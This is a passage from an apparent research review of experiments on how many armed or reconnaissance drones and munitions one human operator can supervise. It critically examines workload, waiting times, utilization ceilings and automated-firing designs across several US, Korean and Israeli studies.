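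| Measure | Cooperative: 4 munitions | Cooperative: 8 | Cooperative: 16 | Manual: 4 munitions | Manual: 8 | Manual: 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets attacked | 3.99 | 7.99 | 15.99 | 3.96 | 7.88 | 15.93 |
| Planning time (seconds) | 22.5 | 36.0 | 70.2 | 39.4 | 61.3 | 105.2 |
| Planning time per munition (seconds) | 5.6 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 9.9 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Spread of strike times (standard deviation, seconds) | 2.2 | 1.5 | 9.1 | 10.2 | 17.6 | 27.4 |
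| Time from authorization to last strike (seconds) | 117 | 125 | 148 | 63 | 66 | 75 |

Even with 16 munitions under manual control, the men attacked nearly every target. Planning time roughly tripled when the number of munitions quadrupled, from 22 to 70 seconds with cooperative control and from 39 to 105 seconds with manual control. The men therefore spent slightly less planning time on each munition when there were more of them. They may have got into a rhythm, or they may have had to do some of the planning only once per attack.

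The number of targets attacked is a crude measure, however, because in every condition it almost equals the number of munitions. It mainly shows that the men sent nearly every munition somewhere. Carretta and colleagues listed false alarms among their measures but gave no results for them, so it is unknown how often the men would have attacked a harmless vehicle. A real operator might also see blurred or partly hidden objects, whereas these men had four clean views and a poster.

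Strike timing suffered much more. With manual control, the spread of strike times grew from 10 seconds with 4 munitions to 27 seconds with 16. Cooperative control kept it to 9 seconds with 16. If a mission can tolerate a spread of about 10 seconds, one man could manage 4 munitions with manual control and 16 with cooperative control. The men seem to have noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), they rated their ability to attack simultaneously with 16 munitions at 1.5 with manual control and 3.83 with cooperative control. They also rated their workload higher with more munitions and with manual control.

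Under cooperative control, the last strike came about twice as long after authorization as under manual control, because some munitions had to take longer routes so that all of them would arrive together. Attacking manually, one munition at a time, could be better against a target that might drive away within two minutes, even though the other targets would get more warning.

The men in Ohio handled 16 munitions while Navy personnel struggled with 16 missiles, even though only the men in Ohio had to look at pictures. This is probably because the Ohio group planned one attack at a time and could work through the targets in order. The Tomahawk operators had less control over when work arrived, since they had to monitor missiles already in flight, answer messages, and drop what they were doing when a new target appeared. The munitions experiment also had only 12 participants and hit scores near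 their maximum, so it would not have detected a modest loss of accuracy.

A much-cited estimate for the same kind of weapon is lower. *Automation Architecture* reports that Lewis and colleagues proposed in 2006 that one operator could effectively control up to eight wide area search munitions. The munitions would detect targets and decide among themselves which should attack, which the review notes real systems could not yet do, while the operator set only the overall goals. The Ohio results do not test this estimate for hypothetical weapons, because the men there classified and assigned targets themselves and never supervised munitions that made such decisions.

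## Four armed drones under four levels of decision support

Researchers at MIT have put the limit for drones that attack air defenses at about five per operator, and the best number at two to four. Both figures trace back to an experiment in which every participant controlled four drones. In that experiment, reported in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) varied how much the software helped and how often the orders changed, to find out how long drones wait for their operator and whether better software shortens the wait.

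### Nineteen targets with deadlines

The drones flew themselves along planned routes to 19 targets in a 30-minute session. At each target, the operator had a 10-second window to arm the weapon and then a 20-second window to fire it. If the operator had not fired by then, the target was lost. After hitting a high-priority target, the drone normally spent another 45 seconds checking the damage. The original plan brought every drone to its targets 30 seconds early, so an operator who received no new orders only had to press the right buttons on time.

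New orders did arrive, however. The quiet session had 7 changes and the busy session had 13, sometimes two or three within a minute. A new target or danger zone might appear, a fault might force a drone to return home, or a message might remove a target from the list. Operators also answered questions by chat, their lowest-priority duty.

Commanders had already chosen the targets and the operators looked at no pictures, so the experiment tested scheduling rather than identification, much like the Tomahawk experiment. The operators did have to notice when a target was no longer on the list, which was the closest they came to judging one.

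The participants were ten men and two women aged 20 to 42. Nine were serving Air Force officers or officer cadets, and nine had some flying experience, but none had operated a military drone. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes and had to reach a minimum standard. Each then did one quiet and one busy session with one of four versions of the software, so only three people used each version.

| Version | What the operator saw | Who armed and fired |
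|---|---|---|
| Manual | A table of targets, deadlines and arrival times | The operator |
| Passive | The same information as a colored timeline of the next 15 minutes | The operator |
| Active | The timeline, with predicted busy periods highlighted and suggestions for delaying a target | The operator |
| Super active | The timeline, with a countdown before each action | The software, unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds |

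The super active version is management by exception. The active version only loosely resembles management by consent, to which the researchers compare it. Its software suggested only changes to the schedule, and the operator still had to request each change and then arm and fire by hand. The super active version relieved the operator of up to 38 timed button presses per session, two for each target. Its advantage could therefore come from giving the operator less to do, regardless of whether a veto works better than an approval.

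### Better scores and a few wrong targets

The researchers scored each session from 0 to 1,000. Operators earned points for destroying targets and checking damage, and lost them for attacking the wrong target, flying into danger zones or returning late. The average score was 734, and scores ranged from 122 to 1,000.

In the quiet session, the four versions produced similar scores. Scores fell in the busy session, where operators with management by exception did significantly better than those with the active version (p = 0.032). The other two groups did not differ significantly from either. Cummings and Mitchell later wrote in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that the active version had scored significantly below all three others, but the original tests found a significant difference only from management by exception. With three people per group, one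 unusually good or bad operator could change the ranking.

Observers also gave operators with management by exception the highest ratings for understanding the current situation. Those ratings depended on how often operators left drones under fire in danger zones and how long drones loitered at targets that the operator had missed or that were no longer on the list. Software that fires on time misses fewer targets, so it can raise the rating without improving the operator's understanding.

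The statistical evidence for the ratings is also weaker than it looks. Mitchell and colleagues report p-values as low as 0.020 from a rank test, but with three people in each group, the smallest two-sided p-value the test can give is 0.10. They must have counted each person's two sessions as separate observations.

They had also planned to measure awareness with the chat questions, but dropped that measure because it disagreed with the observers' ratings. The later paper by Cummings and Mitchell reports the same p-values but attributes them to the chat questions. The two accounts cannot both be right, so the experiment is a poor basis for claims about which software keeps operators most aware.

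The main argument against management by exception was that operators let the software attack targets that commanders had taken off the list, which Mitchell and colleagues call friendly targets in their summary. Operators destroyed eight of these targets across all 24 sessions, seven of them in the busy sessions. The management-by-exception group destroyed more than the passive and active groups, but the manual group destroyed the most. The differences between the groups were far from significant (p = 0.878).

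The scenarios gave each group of three operators about 15 chances to attack a forbidden target. Operators with management by exception correctly called off 13 attacks, so they probably attacked two or three forbidden targets. They used the veto button for only five of the 13. For the other eight, they removed the target from the drone's route, which took more steps.

The researchers read the wrong attacks as automation bias and the slower cancellations as a sign of real understanding. Each could be true at different moments. But bias cannot explain the manual group's errors, because that group had no software to trust. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the manual operators were absorbed in a fixed routine of scanning the displays, or had too little time between the cancellation message and the attack. The lack of time may also have caused some of the errors under management by exception.

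Even a few such errors matter with real weapons. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that management by exception may be unsuitable for releasing weapons, despite its better overall scores, and may suit reconnaissance better. This fits the argument for choosing between consent and exception based on how much harm a wrong action could do. Mitchell and colleagues thought the passive version probably offered the best balance, because it performed at least moderately well on everything and tied with the active version for the fewest wrong attacks.

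### Why the predictions disappointed

The active version was supposed to help operators avoid trouble. Its software looked for periods when several drones would need to arm, fire or check damage at the same time, highlighted them on the timeline, and suggested delaying a target. Operators could then ask commanders for the delay. The chance of approval depended on how many seconds remained before the deadline, *t*:

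chance of approval = 1 − e^(−*t*/450)

Requests made 15 minutes ahead succeeded 86 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for those made five minutes ahead and 12 percent for those made one minute ahead. Operators did not know the formula, but the researchers had told them that earlier requests were more likely to succeed.

In the busy session, operators with the active version made about 27 requests each, more than any other group. Mitchell and colleagues saw them trying to perfect the whole schedule when they should have been dealing with the next few minutes. Fixing one conflict sometimes created another, because every delay could make a drone late for its later targets and the software checked only whether a suggestion fixed the immediate conflict.

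The display also made predicted problems look equally certain however far ahead they were. Warnings about the next five minutes were likely to come true, but warnings about 10 or 15 minutes ahead were much less likely to. According to Cummings and Mitchell, operators allowed for this when they had time to think but treated all the warnings as equally likely when they were busy.

Operators often kept asking for a delay until the last possible moment. The researchers attribute this to the human tendency to overestimate small chances, but repeated requests did improve the odds in the simulator. Each answer took five seconds, and operators could ask as often as they liked. If the answers were independent, someone who asked every five seconds throughout the last minute had a 58 percent chance of success. This was reasonable for saving one target, but it was a bad way to manage four drones because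 the other three got no attention for a minute.

The timeline caused some of the trouble. Operators with the passive and active versions often watched it and ignored the map, so they flew drones through danger zones or tried to fire from a drone that was at the wrong target. The manual group did better than the researchers had expected. These operators had to compare clock times in a table with the clock on the map display, which kept them looking at both screens.

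The poor result does not show that predictions are harmful in general. Mitchell and colleagues say it may be specific to their design, which put no limit on the number of warnings and did not show how uncertain they were. For operator capacity, the result shows that an aid intended to free up time can use more than it saves. The loss may appear only when the mission gets busy, as it did with the active version, which showed no problem in the quiet session.

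### Three ways for a drone to wait

Mitchell and colleagues counted a drone as waiting whenever it needed the operator and was not making progress without help. It might be loitering at a target with nobody firing, flying through a danger zone, or carrying out an order that commanders had withdrawn. They divided the waits into three kinds:

- **Interaction wait:** The operator is working on the drone's problem but has not finished. A drone under fire waits while the operator plots a way out.
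- **Queue wait:** The operator is busy with another drone and turns to this one next.
- **Situation-awareness wait:** The drone needs help and the operator has not noticed.

Cummings and Mitchell reported the averages in their 2008 paper on operator capacity. The shares in the table come from Mitchell and colleagues, except those for interaction waits, which are the remainder after subtracting the other two.

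| Kind of wait | Average per session (seconds) | Share of waiting, quiet session | Share of waiting, busy session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 81.5 | 32% | 17% |
| Queue | 35.0 | 5% | 11% |
| Situation awareness | 263.7 | 63% | 72% |

On average, at least one drone was waiting for 346 seconds of the session, or about 19 percent of it. That is less than the sum of the three averages because two drones could wait at once. In the worst session, the figure was 890 seconds, nearly half the session.

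With four drones, operators lost far more time to problems they had not noticed than to problems waiting in a queue, even though a queue is the more obvious reason one person cannot handle many drones. Delays from unnoticed problems can build up even when the operator has time to spare, so keeping utilization below 70 percent would not necessarily prevent them.

Interaction waits were significantly shorter with the active version and management by exception than with the other two versions, and management by exception also had the shortest total waits. But situation-awareness waits, which made up most of the waiting with every version, did not differ significantly between the four overall. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that one person can supervise only a limited number of vehicles, however autonomous they are, because the person still has to follow what is happening.

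This conclusion depends on how the researchers sorted the waits. The simulator recorded mouse clicks, and the researchers assumed that an operator was attending to whichever drone was selected. A wait counted as lost awareness if the drone had a problem and the operator was not visibly working on it or on another drone. But a wait would also be counted this way if the operator was studying the map or had decided that the drone was not worth saving. Some of the 264 seconds was probably thinking time or deliberate neglect.

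Sessions with longer situation-awareness waits had much lower scores (a correlation of −0.89), but the scoring rules produce part of that relationship. A missed target both lost the operator points and automatically added 30 seconds of waiting. This makes the correlation weaker evidence that inattention caused the poor results.

The participants' limited training is another reason for caution. They had at most two hours of it, plus an extra practice session for two of them. Mitchell and colleagues did not test any experts, but they expected experts to lose less time to unnoticed problems, though they thought these problems would still cause the most waiting.

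### How waiting lowers the predicted capacity

Cummings and Mitchell used these waits to estimate how many vehicles one operator could control. They started from fan-out, an existing formula that divides the time a vehicle can be left alone by the time each intervention takes, and adds one. They then added the queue and situation-awareness waits to the intervention time, which already included interaction waits.

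If a drone can fly unattended for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of the operator's time, the fan-out formula gives 10 ÷ 2 + 1, or six drones. If the drone also waits two minutes before the operator gets to it, the formula gives 10 ÷ 4 + 1, or 3.5 drones. Each drone still needs only two minutes of the operator's time, but it spends longer out of action.

With data from the busy session, adding the waits cut predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software version. The 36 percent cut was for management by exception, which should have removed most of the queues and interaction waits. In the example above, a 36 percent cut corresponds to a wait of about a minute and a half before each intervention, and a 67 percent cut to a wait of eight minutes.

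The large cuts show that a capacity formula without waiting time can greatly overestimate how many drones one person can manage. They don't establish the actual number, because each prediction rests on data from three people and all the waits come from missions with four drones. Waits would probably be longer with eight drones and shorter with two, so a formula that uses the four-drone waits will tend to overstate capacity above four drones and understate it below four. Cummings and Mitchell say the revised formula gives only an upper limit.

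A single capacity figure also doesn't show how quickly an operator can become overloaded. Mitchell and colleagues saw this only in the busy session, and operators reacted in two ways. One concentrated on some of the drones and kept two close to plan, but left another loitering for more than seven minutes, so it missed its last three targets. A second tried to keep all four going, but left one loitering for nearly five minutes, missed six targets and flew a drone through a danger zone. After giving up on one drone, that operator did much better with the other three.

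These are only two sessions, chosen by the researchers as illustrations, but they are the experiment's most direct evidence about the number of drones, because the second operator effectively went from four to three during the mission. They also suggest that capacity changes from minute to minute. In *Dynamic Operator Overload*, a US Naval Research Laboratory study, Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014) adapted the fan-out approach into a dynamic model for predicting workload during supervisory control.

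### Where the limit of five drones comes from

Fan-out accounts for time but not for how much a delay matters. A drone that waits two minutes with nothing urgent to do loses little, while one that waits 30 seconds at a target may lose the target. Cummings, Nehme and Crandall therefore built a cost-based model and published it in the book chapter *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* (2007). *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* summarizes the model.

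The model adds up the costs of operation (such as fuel), missed targets, and delays caused by inefficient human decisions. It combines data from people using the simulator with simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes to a solution and accepts some bad changes early on so that it does not settle too soon on a mediocre answer. The model produces two curves of cost against the number of drones, one for an operator who never causes a delay and one for a realistic operator.

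An invented example shows why there can be a best number of drones per operator. Suppose each drone costs 10 units to fly and each missed target costs 20. With one, two, three, four and five drones, a realistic operator misses 8, 3, 1, 2 and 5 targets. The total costs are 170, 80, 50, 80 and 150, so three drones are cheapest. Up to three, each added drone reaches enough extra targets to cover its cost. After that, the operator falls behind, and each extra drone adds both flying costs and misses.

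The best number of drones depends on the penalties set in the model as well as on the operator. If the penalty for a missed target were only 5 units in this example, two drones would have the same total penalty as three. The same model could therefore give different answers for the same operator, depending on whether the commander must destroy every target or is short of fuel.

For the mission against air defenses, the model put the best number between two and four drones and predicted that performance would fall considerably beyond about five. The experiment included no missions with two, three, five or six drones, so the model estimated performance at those numbers from its assumptions about delays and costs. The estimate is reasonable, but nobody checked it against operators who had more or fewer drones.

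The 2007 review lists the model's prediction of five as if it were a result, in a table of the largest number of drones that an operator "effectively controlled" in each study. It also notes that capacity seems to converge on four or five drones when the software helps with navigation and the operator approves its proposals. Three entries support that pattern, but two of them are limits that researchers chose. Ruff and colleagues tested no more than four drones, and Dunlap's final system design limited operators to four. The third entry is the model's predicted five.

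## Mixed teams of vehicles and operators kept more or less busy

The predicted limit of five armed drones came from waiting times measured in twelve people, who each controlled four identical drones. The same MIT laboratory then built an online test bed, the Research Environment for Supervisory Control of Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicles (RESCHU), so that many more people could take part. *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme, 2009) reports an experiment that used RESCHU to give 74 people five vehicles each, in three mixes, and recorded how busy they were. These measurements allow a direct check on whether performance falls once operators are busy more than 70 percent of the time.

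### Five vehicles in three mixes

The participants were 68 men and 6 women, and ten of them had some experience with unmanned vehicles. They followed a tutorial, practiced for about ten minutes, and then ran one ten-minute mission. The best scorer won a $200 gift certificate. In an earlier, smaller trial, remote participants did about as well as those in the laboratory, but with 15 people in each group, a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

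Most of the vehicles traveled to places where the operator had to find a particular object, such as a swimming pool or a helipad. When a vehicle arrived, an alert flashed. The operator opened the camera, panned and zoomed until the object came into view, and marked it, which took about 25 seconds. Software then chose the vehicle's next destination, often not the most sensible one, and the operator could change it. The operator's highest priority was routing vehicles around danger zones that kept changing.

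The medium-altitude drones, modeled loosely on the Predator, and the slower underwater vehicles did this work. A high-altitude drone, like the Global Hawk, only visited places where the object to find had not yet been specified. When it arrived, the operator clicked once to reveal what to look for, and another vehicle then had to do the searching.

| Team | Participants | Utilization | Average wait before a search (seconds) | Share of possible targets identified |
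|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five medium-altitude drones | 26 | 70.2% | 47.9 | 23.6% |
| Three medium-altitude drones, two underwater vehicles | 25 | 63.9% | 36.3 | 32.8% |
| Two medium-altitude drones, two underwater vehicles, one high-altitude drone | 23 | 53.7% | 25.2 | 28.0% |

Utilization differed significantly between all three teams. Waiting time differed significantly only between the first and third teams, and the share of targets identified differed significantly only between the first and second.

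These results don't show that mixed teams are easier to run, because each change to the team also reduced the work. Underwater vehicles arrive less often, and the high-altitude drone needs only a click. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) had already found, in a computer simulation without human participants, that whether a mixed team did better than a uniform one depended heavily on whether it left the operator less busy and on how the operator chose which vehicle to serve next.

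Variety can do harm even when the total work stays the same. In Nehme's later simulations, waits grew once task times varied by more than about 40 percent. If every task takes 25 seconds, a vehicle that needs help while the operator is busy with another waits 12.5 seconds on average, half the length of a task. If half the tasks take 5 seconds and half take 45, the average task is still 25 seconds, but the vehicle is nine times as likely to need help during a long task as during a short one, so its average wait rises to 20.5 seconds. Nehme suggests that this effect may explain why the third team, which kept operators least busy, did not score best.

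The scores can also mislead, because each is the share of targets that a team could have identified. A fast team could identify more targets, so its operators can identify more and still score lower. Nehme reported the raw counts in a follow-up experiment with modified versions of the teams. Operators with drones of one type were busier than those with the most varied team (64.9 against 56.1 percent) and identified more objects (15.1 against 10.1).

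### How delays grow as operators get busier

Comparing teams gives only three levels of utilization, so Nehme also divided each ten-minute mission into four windows. For each window, Nehme calculated the participant's utilization and reaction time when a danger zone blocked a vehicle's path. Avoiding these zones was the top priority, so a slow reaction probably meant that the participant had not noticed the problem. Waiting for the operator to notice a problem was also the main kind of waiting in the four-drone experiment.

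With five medium-altitude drones, people reacted more slowly when they were 70 to 90 percent busy than when they were 60 to 70 percent busy. With the second team, they were slowest at 80 to 90 percent, but also slow at 30 to 40 percent. With the most varied team, they were slowest at 80 to 90 percent and fastest when they were least busy. They were also significantly slower at 60 to 70 percent than at 30 to 40 percent.

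Delays seemed to increase gradually rather than jump at a threshold. They changed little through the middle of the range, began to grow somewhere between 60 and 80 percent depending on the team, and were clearly longer above 80 percent. The bands were ten points wide, too coarse to show whether there was a sharp break at exactly 70 percent. Some bands also held few measurements, with only seven and eight in the top two for the most varied team. At the low end, the results for the second and third teams conflict, so it is unclear whether people with little to do react more slowly.

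The share of targets identified followed a similar pattern when Nehme pooled the teams and adjusted for their differences. People scored best when they were busy 60 to 70 percent of the time and worst at 80 to 90 percent. Scores were somewhat lower at 70 to 80 percent than at 60 to 70 percent (p = 0.02), which seems to support the familiar ceiling, but Nehme's p-values are not adjusted for the 15 possible comparisons among the six bands. With a strict correction, only the gap between 60 to 70 percent and 80 to 90 percent remains significant.

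The fall in scores at high utilization may also be partly due to slow operators rather than overload. A person who takes 40 seconds over a search that others finish in 20 will be busier and identify fewer targets, even with the same vehicles. Comparing teams avoids this problem because Nehme assigned each operator a team, but differences between the vehicles could then affect the scores.

Operators also have some control over how busy they are. People with the most varied team spent 27.6 seconds on each search, compared with about 24 for the other two groups. Nehme suggests that a slower pace made them comfortable spending longer, but the experiment did not test this.

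In *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) used the RESCHU data to improve a simulation of operators and their vehicles. When they added the link between high utilization and long waits, the simulation reproduced the results more accurately and made better predictions for other teams.

Nehme had tried something similar with an older experiment, in which 32 people used two, four, six or eight ground robots to collect objects from a maze. Scores rose with the number of robots up to six, but were not significantly better with eight. The simulation matched these results best when it assumed no loss of attention between 30 and 70 percent utilization and a growing loss on either side. This is weak evidence for a ceiling of 70 percent and a floor of 30, because Nehme had set the size of the loss to fit the same data and compared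 only three versions of the curve. A range of 25 to 75 percent might have fitted as well.

### Prompting operators to replan

A second MIT test bed, OPS-USERS, automated more of the work. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues had each participant supervise a helicopter drone, a fixed-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. The mission was to find and track moving targets and destroy the hostile ones.

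The vehicles divided the tasks by auction. Each one bid for a task according to how much that task would improve its own plan, and the highest bidder got it. The operator decided which tasks belonged on the list, labeled each new target as hostile, unknown or friendly, and approved every attack. The software could not send out a new plan until the operator approved it, an arrangement called management by consent.

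Each participant ran three ten-minute missions. The software prompted them to look at a new plan every 30 seconds in one mission, every 45 in another, and every 120 in the third. They could accept the plan, alter it or keep the old one. For comparison, one person ran 27 missions as a "perfectly obedient" operator, who accepted every plan within about half a second and never suggested a place to search.

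The participants covered up to 30 percent more ground than the obedient operator. They found at least 20 percent more targets at every interval between prompts, and up to 50 percent more. They did no better at tracking or destroying targets, which depended on quick calculation or fixed rules.

To save computing time, each vehicle planned its search only four waypoints ahead, so it tended to overlook promising areas farther away. Operators probably helped with the search because they could see a large unsearched area on the map and send a vehicle there.

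However, the 50 percent figure comes from only nine of the 31 participants, those who responded to the prompts as instructed. Cummings and colleagues chose to analyze this group partly because it had performed significantly better than the other 22, most of whom ignored the software some or all of the time. Ordinary operators would presumably add less than these cooperative ones, and the paper cites evidence that operators who refuse to work with the software can make the whole system perform worse.

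The nine operators were busy 44 percent of the time on average, with no significant difference between the three intervals. But they covered less ground and found fewer targets when prompted every 30 seconds than when prompted every 120 seconds. If frequent interruptions caused this, operators' performance can decline at utilization well below 70 percent. But the software was partly responsible, since the obedient operator's vehicles also covered less ground when new plans came more often. The researchers think that frequent plans gave the vehicles more targets to follow or attack, leaving them less time to search.

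### Four hours with almost nothing to do

At the slowest pace, one prompt every two minutes, the cooperative participants had reviewed plans more often than the prompts called for. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control of Networked Unmanned Vehicles*, took this as a sign that people have trouble tolerating too little work, and designed a mission to test this idea. Real drone missions can last 8 to 12 hours, with long stretches when nothing happens.

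Hart used the same test bed but slowed the vehicles to a tenth of their speed, so that crossing the map took almost an hour. One target appeared in each of the mission's four hours. The software prompted participants to review the plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. They came in groups of three to a mock control room, where each ran a separate mission. They had food, magazines, their phones, and a second screen with internet access, and Hart filmed them. Everyone received $125, and the best performer also won a $250 gift card. Software failures ruined the data from nine people, leaving 30 with an average age of 23.

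The mission required operators to be busy 1.87 percent of the time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. They were actually busy 11.4 percent of the time, or about 27 minutes. They spent the extra time on additional searches, unrequested changes to the plan, and edits to target labels. The three groups were meant to have 15, 10 and 5 percent utilization, but they all ended up at about the same level.

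Participants were still extremely bored. On average, they spent 34 percent of the time looking at the mission and doing nothing else, 22 percent looking at it while they ate, stretched, chatted or played a game, and 44 percent not looking at it at all. They spent most of the time they weren't looking on phones, homework, email and books. The time they gave entirely to the mission fell over the first three hours and then leveled off.

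Busier participants did better at finding and destroying targets. Each percentage point of utilization was associated with an improvement of about 0.04 in the target-finding score (0 to 4) and about 0.09 in the score for destroying hostile targets (0 to 2). Utilization alone accounted for about a quarter of the variation in target finding.

However, tracking got worse by about 0.6 percentage points for each extra point of utilization. The software could follow known targets by itself, and the operators' extra changes delayed it in assigning vehicles to track them. In the shorter experiment, too, human guidance helped only with the search. Busier participants also answered fewer questions about the mission correctly, so activity was not a reliable sign that they knew what was going on.

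These results do not show that giving bored operators more work would improve their search. Hart tried to vary the workload but could not, because the participants adjusted it themselves. The remaining differences in utilization were between people. Those who paid more attention also did more, so diligence may explain both their activity and their scores.

The winner, a 19-year-old student, concentrated on the mission 75 percent of the time and barely spoke, but some distracted participants also did well. Two of the top eight spent about 70 percent of the time not looking at the mission. The man who came second spent about two hours in a political debate with another participant, but he looked back at his mission about 42 times an hour. His vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map, so he probably missed little in between. The woman he was debating looked at her own laptop in the pauses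 instead, and did not make the top eight.

Hart tested the Yerkes-Dodson law, the idea in psychology that performance is best at a moderate level of arousal, by comparing these results with those from the ten-minute missions, in which people were busy 30 to 70 percent of the time. Some of the best and some of the worst scores came from the four-hour mission. More than a third of its participants destroyed both hostile targets, and five of the 30 destroyed neither. In the ten-minute missions, everyone destroyed at least one of the five hostile targets, but nobody destroyed them all.

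The two missions differed in length, speed and number of targets as well as workload, so Hart's conclusion that the law does not hold for this kind of work is too strong. Destroying two targets in four hours is not comparable to destroying five in ten minutes. The spread of the scores matters more for operations, because a good average is of little use to a commander with only one operator on duty if one operator in six misses every hostile target.

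### A station that follows the operator's eyes

If too much and too little work can both cause trouble, a control station might adjust to its operator. Hart suggested automation that takes over tasks when the operator is overloaded and returns some when the operator is idle. The image-analysis software in Ruff and Calhoun's Air Force experiments already changed its level of automation when performance changed. Other designers have tried to detect overload from bodily signals before performance suffers.

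*Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment* (Lim, Choi and Yang, 2019) tested a station that used an eye tracker. The 30 volunteers, recruited at a university in Seoul, supervised six drones that flew themselves along fixed routes. Whenever a drone entered a marked zone, the volunteer had a few seconds to look at a photograph, decide whether it contained a given target, and click one of two buttons. On a reconnaissance mission, volunteers reported the target as found or absent, and on a strike mission they fired or called off the attack. Each session had 170 of these decisions.

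The new station added four features to the ordinary one. Time bars on the map turned red when a drone had five seconds or less left in its zone. The drone's own panel changed color in the same way and also showed the seconds remaining. The fourth feature used the operator's gaze, the time left for each drone, and the operator's usual speed to recommend which drone to deal with next. An operator who normally needs three seconds should skip a drone with two seconds left and go to one with four, since trying the first could mean running out of time on both.

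| Measure | Ordinary station | Adaptive station |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per decision (seconds) | 3.20 | 2.93 |
| Decisions completed | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Decisions correct | 88.4% | 90.4% |
| Fan-out (estimated number of drones per operator) | 3.01 | 3.26 |

All four differences were statistically significant but small. Two percentage points of 170 decisions is three or four more correct answers. One part of the paper says the order of the two stations was random, but another lists the ordinary station first for everyone. If everyone did use the adaptive station second, practice could account for much of the gain.

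The experiment also provides little evidence that the eye tracker helped. The volunteers used all four additions together, so their separate effects can't be distinguished. They rated the colored panels and the countdown, which need only a clock, well above the recommendation that relied on their gaze. Their pupils were slightly smaller with the adaptive station, which Lim and colleagues read as a sign of lower workload, but pupils also shrink in brighter light, and the new panels' color changes may have changed the brightness.

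Capacity formulas can be misleading. The fan-out figures suggested that a volunteer could manage about three drones, but every volunteer was managing six and, on average, they completed more than 95 percent of the decisions. The formula divides the time available for the decisions by the time spent making them, which does not translate directly into a number of drones when the drones need attention at different moments.

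The researchers did not report utilization, but their figures allow a rough estimate. At 3.2 seconds each, 170 decisions take about 544 seconds, or 91 percent of a ten-minute session. The same estimate for the adaptive station is 83 percent. Operators probably spent some of that time waiting, so true utilization may be lower. Even so, they may well have been busy far more than 70 percent of the time while losing only about one decision in twenty. The decisions were brief, simple and independent, and the mission was too short to tire anyone.

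### Planning with a 70 percent ceiling

These experiments support some upper limit on how busy operators should be. In RESCHU, people reacted more slowly and identified fewer targets when they were busy more than 80 percent of the time, and the first signs of trouble appeared between 60 and 80 percent. Seventy percent is a reasonable planning figure because it falls inside that range, but the RESCHU data do not show that it is the exact limit.

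Nehme's utilization figures also leave out time spent monitoring the map and deciding where to send a vehicle next, because the software could log only what people did on the screen. A RESCHU operator measured at 70 percent was therefore busier than one who is 70 percent busy by Cummings and Mitchell's broader definition. A system that counts this time would need a higher ceiling than the RESCHU results suggest, but nobody has measured how much higher.

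A strict limit on how busy an operator may be can rule out teams that would identify more targets. In a simulation to find the best number of medium-altitude drones for one operator, Nehme rejected any team that would keep the operator busy more than 70 percent of the time, citing the Tomahawk experiment and Schmidt's study of air traffic controllers. This limit ruled out six and seven drones. Yet the simulated operator identified 2.5 percent more objects with seven drones than with six, though each drone waited 32 percent longer for attention. Seven might be the better choice if drones are cheap and a late picture is as good as an early one, but if the targets are likely to move, the wait could make even five too many.

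The 70 percent ceiling on utilization doesn't help planners when operators have little to do, and measured utilization can mislead them. Hart's participants were busy 11.4 percent of the time with four vehicles. Scaling that up to 70 percent would give each operator about 25 vehicles, or about 150 if only the work the mission required were counted. Neither figure is credible, because the operators created most of the measured work themselves, and because an operator who looks away for nearly half the mission will notice problems late no matter how few vehicles there are.

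## Experienced Israeli operators working alone and in teams

Most people in the MIT experiments had never operated a drone, so the limits measured there may partly reflect inexperience. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports four studies of Israeli military operators with years of practice, conducted in a laboratory that resembled a real control room. Two tested how many drones one person could monitor or control, and the other two compared one operator with a team.

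The researchers tested a control station on a few operators, changed what hadn't worked and tested it again, at least a month later in the first study. This is a sensible way to improve a display but a weak way to measure operator capacity. The same men used each new version after practicing on the last one, so the effects of practice and redesign can't be separated.

### Watching up to twenty drones for faults

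The first study tested how many drones one person could watch for technical faults. The participants were five male reserve soldiers with four to seven years of experience operating military drones. For each drone, they compared 13 readings with a printed checklist of correct values, which changed with the stage of the flight. They could see only one drone's readings at a time and also had to check on a map that the drone was on its route.

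With five drones, the operators took five minutes to check each one, so a full round took 25 minutes. They noticed most faults late and needed 13 minutes on average to find the cause. They took three minutes to notice that a drone had left its route. Within an hour they found the work exhausting, and they could not imagine adding a sixth drone.

Most of the improvement came from a redesigned screen that showed all the drones at once and marked each reading as normal, a warning or a fault. With it, operators noticed a fault in about five seconds, and a check took two minutes. They did equally well with ten drones, the most that fitted on the screen.

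The researchers then grouped the readings under four icons per drone and gradually raised the number of drones from 10 to 20. The men reported a high workload and felt they were losing control when the 17th drone arrived. In the next version, each drone had a single icon on the map and an alert if it left its route. This cut the time operators took to notice a detour from three minutes to five seconds. Operators coped with 15 to 17 drones, and Porat and colleagues concluded that one experienced person can supervise 15 efficiently.

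The last version added graphs of how each reading had changed over time. With the graphs, operators found the cause of a fault within five minutes in 95 percent of cases, but they managed only ten drones. The limit fell because the graphs gave them a reason to investigate, which took time.

So the limit of 15 drones applies to noticing faults, not to diagnosing them. If each drone develops a fault every two hours, 15 drones produce one every eight minutes. An operator who needs 13 minutes to diagnose each fault falls steadily further behind. One who needs five minutes can keep up, but spends more than 60 percent of the shift on diagnosis. Porat and colleagues do not report how often faults occurred, or how many the men missed at 15, 17 or 20 drones. They based the top of the range largely on when the men felt they were losing control.

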